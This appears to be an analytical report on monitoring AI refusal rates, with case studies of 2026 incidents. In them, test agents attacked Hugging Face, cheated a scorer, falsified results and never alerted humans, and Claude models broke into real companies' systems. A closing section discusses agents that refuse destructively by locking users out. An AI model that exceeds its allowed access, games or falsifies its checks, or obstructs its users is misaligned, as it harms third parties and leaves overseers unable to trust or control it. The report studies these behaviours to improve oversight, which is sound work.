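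To check whether the change was due to chance, the researchers sent GPT-4.1 several of the pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had passed every scheduled run until then. A single attempt per page can miss a page that the model now usually refuses, so operators should repeat any probe whose result matters.

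*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed language models, recommends recording the share of a fixed set of requests whose outcome differs between two versions. This shows changes that the overall refusal rate misses. If an update makes a model refuse 20 harmless probes it used to answer, and answer 20 it used to refuse, the refusal rate stays the same, but 40 requests need review. *RADE* adds that the statistic can't detect when the model still answers a request but gives a worse answer. Some outcomes will also differ by chance, so a sensible baseline is the share that differs between two runs of the old version.

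An operator should check the provider's terms before starting. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that six of nine AI providers either restricted benchmarking or prohibited competing uses in language broad enough to discourage it.

### What a usable monitor records

Interpreting a change in the number of refusals requires other information, starting with the model's version, because a new release can raise or lower the refusal rate. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused far less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often.

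The name an operator uses to call a model may not identify a specific version. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to successive models over ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to Abraham and Bucknall. All nine providers they examined offer dated or versioned names, and an operator should use one where possible and log it with every request. A provider can still change its filters, hidden instructions or routing without changing the name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls such changes version drift, and uses product drift to mean replacing or removing the model behind a name. A log of versions can reveal a replacement, but an operator will probably need repeated probes to detect a silent change in the filters.

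Operators need to count provider blocks separately from the model's own refusals, because the two can change at different times and may concern different hazards. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) uses a single refusal rate that includes refusals by the model, inputs that a guard program labels unsafe, and responses with no usable answer. That suits a study of how often a defence obstructs harmless work, but an operator monitoring a system would be unable to tell from such a rate whether to change the instructions, complain to the provider or repair a fault. The format of a response is not a reliable way to separate these cases either, since Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 returned some refusals as error codes and others as ordinary text.

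Operators need a detector to count refusals written in ordinary text. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists classifiers trained to recognise refusals, besides the phrase searches and model judges that benchmarks use. The choice of detector can change the count severalfold. In one of Kireyev's logs of GPT-4o mini, the main judge found 978 refusals among risky requests and a second judge found 339. An operator who replaces the detector should run the old and new ones on the same month of logs, or a difference between detectors will look like a change in the model.

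The monitor should also record the type of task and, where staff or customers use more than one language, the language. *HealMed* (2026) tested medical questions in nine languages and found that GPT-4o refused none of 400 open-ended questions in English and 2%, or only eight, in Zulu. The paper warns that providers' policies may contribute to such differences. The result is still a reason to take language into account when comparing the refusal rates of two regional offices.

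Retries distort the refusal rate if the monitor counts each attempt as a new request. If 59 of 1,000 requests are refused and each refused user tries twice more without success, the log contains 177 refusals in 1,118 attempts, and the rate rises from 5.9% to 15.8% with no new hazard. A monitor should link attempts at the same request and report both how many requests were refused at least once and how many eventually succeeded. A request that succeeds on the third wording deserves a closer look than one that succeeds on the first, since the user may have either removed an alarming word from an honest question or disguised a harmful one.

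The last component is human review of a random sample of refusals, which gives a direct estimate of the predictive value. With 200 refusals and a true value of 16%, the estimate would usually fall between 11% and 21%, which is precise enough to distinguish an attack from a model that refuses too readily in the earlier table.

Reviewers also have to read requests that the model accepted to find the hazards it missed. This is slow when hazards are rare. At a 1% base rate and a 95% hit rate, only about one accepted request in 2,000 is hazardous. If reviewers read 1,000 of them and find nothing, the operator can be fairly confident that the model catches at least three-quarters of hazards, but can't distinguish 80% from 95%. Reading a larger share of accepted requests in sensitive task types than in the rest is more efficient, with the results weighted to correct for the uneven sampling. Reviewers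 should check the model's work as well as the request, because the model may have accepted a task and then covertly refused to do it.

### Many refusals from one model

The number of refusals is not strong evidence of a hazard if the agents are copies of one model reading the same text, even when fifty of them refuse on the same morning.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the amount of randomness in the output. Depending on the model, between 72% and 82% of the prompts got the same kind of response all 20 times. Larsen stresses the prompts whose responses varied, because they make a single test unreliable. For someone counting alarms, the agreement is more important, because it means that copies of a model tend to repeat one another's mistakes.

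Two independent refusals, each with the likelihood ratio of 19 used earlier, would multiply the odds of hazard by 361. Suppose instead that after one copy refuses a request, another copy has an 80% chance of refusing it too if the request is harmless and a 98% chance if it is hazardous. These figures are invented but consistent with what Larsen found. The second refusal then multiplies the odds by 98 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, and the two together multiply them by 23. GPT-4.1's 100 refusals of a Wikipedia page on the history of abortion are the extreme case. They showed very precisely how the model treats that page, but gave no more reason than the first refusal did to think the page is dangerous.

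Refusals can cluster by user as well as by text. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo log with the empty messages, accounting for repeated conversations by the same users made the margin of error 6.55 times as wide. The estimate from nearly 30,000 conversations was therefore about as precise as one from 700 independent conversations.

Fifty refusals are stronger evidence of a hazard if they have different causes. If agents working on separate files each quote a different suspicious line, the operator has several pieces of evidence that something is wrong with the repository. A monitor can group refusals that share a file, a standing instruction, a user or a model version, and count the groups. A sudden rise across unrelated teams just after an update most likely has a single cause at the provider.

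### What happens when the refusal rate becomes a target

A manager who sees a refusal rate of 5.9% may reasonably want it lower. But once someone's bonus or contract depends on the rate, it can fall for reasons unrelated to better judgement.

Suppose the target refusal rate is 3%. The vendor could reach it by making the AI less cautious. Under a standard statistical model of detection, if the AI became no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, its hit rate would be about 90% and its false-alarm rate about 2.1%. Each refusal would be better evidence of hazard, since 30% of refusals would be of harmful requests instead of 16%, but missed hazards would double from 50 to about 100 per 100,000 requests. For some operators that is a good trade. The measured refusal rate would also fall to 3% if the AI became better at recognising harmless work, or if half of its refusals turned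 into vague partial answers that the detector doesn't count.

A lower refusal rate may reflect little change in how a model treats sensitive material. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of their pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, but 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%. Nearly all of the apparent reduction in over-refusal was therefore in refusals about length, which don't warn of danger. The rates also exclude responses that altered or shortened the text without openly refusing, which Dai and colleagues say are increasingly common in newer models like GPT-5.

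A required minimum refusal rate would cause the opposite problem. A vendor that has to show a high rate as proof of caution can reach it most easily by refusing more harmless requests, since there are so many of them.

Targets based on a probe set are harder to meet by accident but can still mislead. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a provider to re-evaluate its model when refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts change significantly. They warn that providers may then optimise for those prompts while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest replacing the prompts from time to time, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, and expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it. Results from different prompts are not comparable, so an operator can keep a private core of probes unchanged for years and add a fresh batch at each update. If the model improves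 on the core but not on the fresh batch, it has probably overfitted to the core.

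## Incident reports: agents that withdrew and agents that did not

A count of refusals rarely shows what an agent had seen before it stopped or whether anyone acted on its refusal. Incident investigators can sometimes find out both, and unlike people reading ordinary logs, they already know the hazard was real.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack is one of the year's best-documented cases. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records, and they describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

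OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the scoring system. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

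### Agents that saw a problem and carried on

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so the investigators could check whether the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended, and the investigators found none that thought the attack was part of the task. This recognition rarely changed what the agents did. One wrote "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued.

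Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part at all. It inferred that another agent was probably behind some malicious uploads to Hugging Face, and decided to keep away. This was a true alarm, and it was useful because the agent named the account involved in its reasoning, so anyone at Hugging Face who had received it could have looked at that account.

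A second agent held a key that would have let it restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. It did neither, on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials to explore the company's systems. Its objection was real, but an operator would have been wrong to take it as a sign that the agent had withdrawn.

In another case, an agent that had found e-mail credentials considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the message as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. Both agents were using a computer that the group had already broken into, and the one that objected probably took part in the attack as well.

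### Why the objections reached no one

The investigators had a language model search all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts to find out whether any agent had tried to warn people. It returned ten candidates, several of them mistaken. Between three and six agents had considered alerting humans, but none had tried.

The same model summarised the reasons these agents gave. One agent considered reporting some exposed credentials but decided this was not its task. Others saw no easy way to report anything, because they were running unattended with no user to tell, and they did not look for another way. Some agents treated the message board as the proper authority, including one that found a private key in a log and asked the board for urgent containment. But the board's readers were other agents, many of which were taking part in the attack.

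OpenAI's staff got an early warning of trouble on 4 July, before this group of agents started, when traffic from earlier agents caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems. A security investigation began the next day, and OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Most agents had stopped running by then, probably because some outside process had ended them.

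These events suggest that a refusal works as a warning only if a person learns of it. The vetoed e-mail is a partial exception, because the objection protected the dataset's owner even though no person knew of it. Agents in larger groups can also object to one another's conduct. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the AI company DeepMind's account of 100 agents working on 71 mathematics problems. After 57 minutes, one agent found a way to cheat the automatic grader, and the method spread through the group's shared library within half an hour. Other agents, which DeepMind calls whistleblowers, later challenged the cheating without human intervention.

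Objections between agents can therefore limit harm, but operators do not learn from them that anything is wrong. The agent that declined to attack Hugging Face did little to limit the harm, since about 700 others carried on.

Operators could give agents a way to report problems and tell them that reporting is part of their job. That would address two of the recorded reasons for staying silent, though agents that saw the message board as the proper authority might still have reported only to the board. The incident does not show whether the agents would have used such a tool. An operator could find out by planting a recognisable hazard in some test tasks and a harmless lookalike in others, then comparing agents with and without a reporting tool. The lookalikes matter because agents that also reported harmless oddities would soon produce more reports than anyone could read.

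### What the silence of hundreds of agents was worth

The 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and none of them reported it. Suppose a manager had assumed that each agent independently had a 1% chance of reporting an attack it saw. The chance of all 700 staying silent during an attack would then be about 0.09%, so the manager could have taken their silence as near-proof that there was no attack. If agents almost never report a hazard, their silence barely changes the odds of that hazard, however many agents are running.

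The manager's assumption of independence would also have been wrong. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They read the same board, and some said that others' participation was a reason to join in, so each agent that joined may have made the next one less likely to object. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of a model.

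Agents can also fail to refuse because none of them saw enough of the plan to object. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites a hacking group that divided an attack among several agents to get around a model's safeguards. An agent that receives one harmless-looking piece of such a plan has no reason to refuse it.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning. A program that searched this reasoning for remarks about exceeding the task's scope might have raised an alarm, while an operator waiting for a refusal would have had no warning. The investigation did not measure how often agents write similar remarks during harmless work, so it cannot show how well such a search would work in practice. A model may also leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did.

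### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents on the message board ended their own runs early, or made their own tasks impossible to complete, to help other agents cheat. This could easily be mistaken for a refusal in which an agent gives up its own chance of success.

The group wanted to know how the scoring worked and whether agents could tamper with it, and some experiments put at risk the run of the agent doing them. Coordinating agents sent recruiters to find volunteers, preferably ones with little of their computing budget left. One volunteer could go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it agreed. Another agent, with a very large budget left, hesitated to end its run for the team but gave in when others urged it to.

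A sacrifice supports a warning only if agents would not make it for other reasons. These agents did, so an operator who saw only that a run had ended with most of its budget unspent could not have inferred that the agent had met something dangerous. The sacrifice was also smaller than it looked. Many of the volunteers thought they had little left to lose because they believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer to their task illegitimately. They were wrong about that too, because OpenAI was not running the check they feared.

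Backing out of misconduct can be equally misleading, because an agent may do it for reasons other than a change of heart. One agent prepared a script that would have tampered with the scoring of its task, then deleted it minutes before submitting its answer. According to its reasoning, the agent had estimated that the script was more likely to ruin its score than to help.

In both situations, an operator would have to read the agent's reasons to know whether its behaviour was a warning. Even those records need careful reading, because agents falsified commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments in deceiving the scorer.

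### A model that stopped on reaching a real system

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a hacking test. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but misconfigured test machines gave them access.

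One of the three models, an internal research model, stopped once it recognised that it had reached a real production system, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after judging that the system was probably real. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that this was "the only case" in which a model did so. In two of the four runs involved, Opus 4.7 wrongly decided that the testers had included the real company on purpose. The models faced different situations, so the incidents do not show that the research model is generally more cautious.

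The research model's withdrawal was a true alarm, but it came after the model had gained access and does not seem to have alerted anyone. Anthropic found all three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. It halted its hacking tests on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems* reports that the earliest incident dated from April and that two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

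Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the tests, knew about the faulty configuration before the review. Anyone who had investigated at the time why the research model stopped could have discovered the break-in and the open internet connection that made it possible. In a long series of automated tests, an abandoned run can easily be mistaken for an ordinary failure, so operators who want such warnings need software that distinguishes runs the model chose to stop from runs it failed.

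The false statement about internet access probably also suppressed warnings. Anthropic says that in most cases the models were wrong about whether their surroundings were real. A model that believes such a statement has a reason to treat a real company's website as part of the exercise, so an operator who makes the statement cannot take the lack of refusals as evidence that the targets are fictional.

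### Why these cases do not give a rate

The hit rate is unknown because nobody counted the refusals among the 533 agents. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined, but it is an example that came up in their work. There may have been others, so one in 533, or about 0.2%, is not a meaningful rate. They ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, including one for attempts to alert humans but none for agents that declined to take part.

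Not joining the attack does not show that an agent refused, since it may have run out of budget before the attack began. Up to 53 of the 533 agents did not join quickly, and about 500 of the 1,200 on the board never joined. Some had finished or crashed before the attack began, and a few kept working on their own tasks.

The transcripts leave out many of the agents most likely to have refused something. For the final analysis, OpenAI supplied the records of agents that had left traces of contact with the main message board. An agent that refused its hacking task at the start, or accepted that the task was impossible and stopped, would probably never have found the board.

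The finding that no agent tried to alert humans is firmer, since it comes from a search of the whole set, which covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But GPT-5.6 Sol did the search, and Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and, in at least one transcript, missed that the agent had falsified records. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which may make the examples of restraint look more principled than they were. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model doing the search had misled them.

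Even a perfect count of refusals in this incident would give only a hit rate for one unusual event, not a false-alarm rate, because an incident report contains no harmless cases. Incidents are also an unrepresentative sample of hazards. If every agent had refused at the outset, there would have been no attack to investigate. Anthropic's three incidents are all cases in which a model broke into something, so they would not include a run where Claude noticed the open connection and stopped before touching anything.

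Both companies had also switched off safeguards for these tests. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual hacking filters, and Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Anthropic says its safeguards would have stopped its models. In ordinary use, an operator might have seen the provider block actions that these agents did not refuse.

### When the refusal itself does the damage

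The agents in these incidents did too little to make their objections known, but an agent can also go too far. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, criticises agents that respond to a suspect request by acting against the user. Its examples include locking people out of their own systems and writing notes into shared memory to stop other agents from completing a task.

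In a third example, an attacker plants text about hacking in a file. The text triggers the provider's filter, and the service hands the conversation to a weaker model that is easier to manipulate. The filter correctly detects hostile input, but the switch leaves the user less protected against it.

A lock-out reaches a person, which the July objections did not, but it also makes every false alarm far more harmful. In the earlier example with 100,000 requests and a 1% base rate, the model refused 4,950 harmless requests. If each refusal were a lock-out instead of a short message, it would cause an outage rather than an irritation. An agent should therefore need much stronger evidence to lock a system than to decline a request.

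As hadad points out, an attacker who can put a file or an e-mail in front of the agent can also make an innocent user look guilty, so that the agent locks that user out. Attackers can therefore partly control the false-alarm rate. Developers also train models to hold firm when users argue against a refusal, because people trying to misuse a model argue too. An innocent user would therefore find it hard to persuade the agent to lift the lock.

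In hadad's hypothetical example of what could go wrong, routine maintenance at a hospital sets off a false alarm, and an agent locks the medical records while doctors are treating patients. The post also cites a real case in which an agent reportedly locked someone out of a start-up's AI system for more than 24 hours, but the account is second-hand and does not show how common such behaviour is. The post makes two further claims that are plausible but unsupported by data: that business customers would abandon careful developers, and that criminals would isolate their agents so that a lock-out had no effect.

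The attack on Hugging Face suggests an objection to hadad's rule. If the agent that declined had obstructed the others, for example by disabling the stolen credentials, it might have protected the company. The post allows for exceptions in very extreme cases, and it is mainly about harm to an agent's own user, which obstruction would not have caused here. But the board shows how unreliable an agent's grounds for intervening can be. Any agent could post there under any name, and one accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. An agent that obstructed its peers because of such messages could just as easily have been led to obstruct harmless work.

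Instead, hadad proposes that the agent stop and say so, and that the provider decide whether to suspend the account or, in severe cases, notify the authorities. This requires someone at the provider to receive the message, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no visible way to make that happen.
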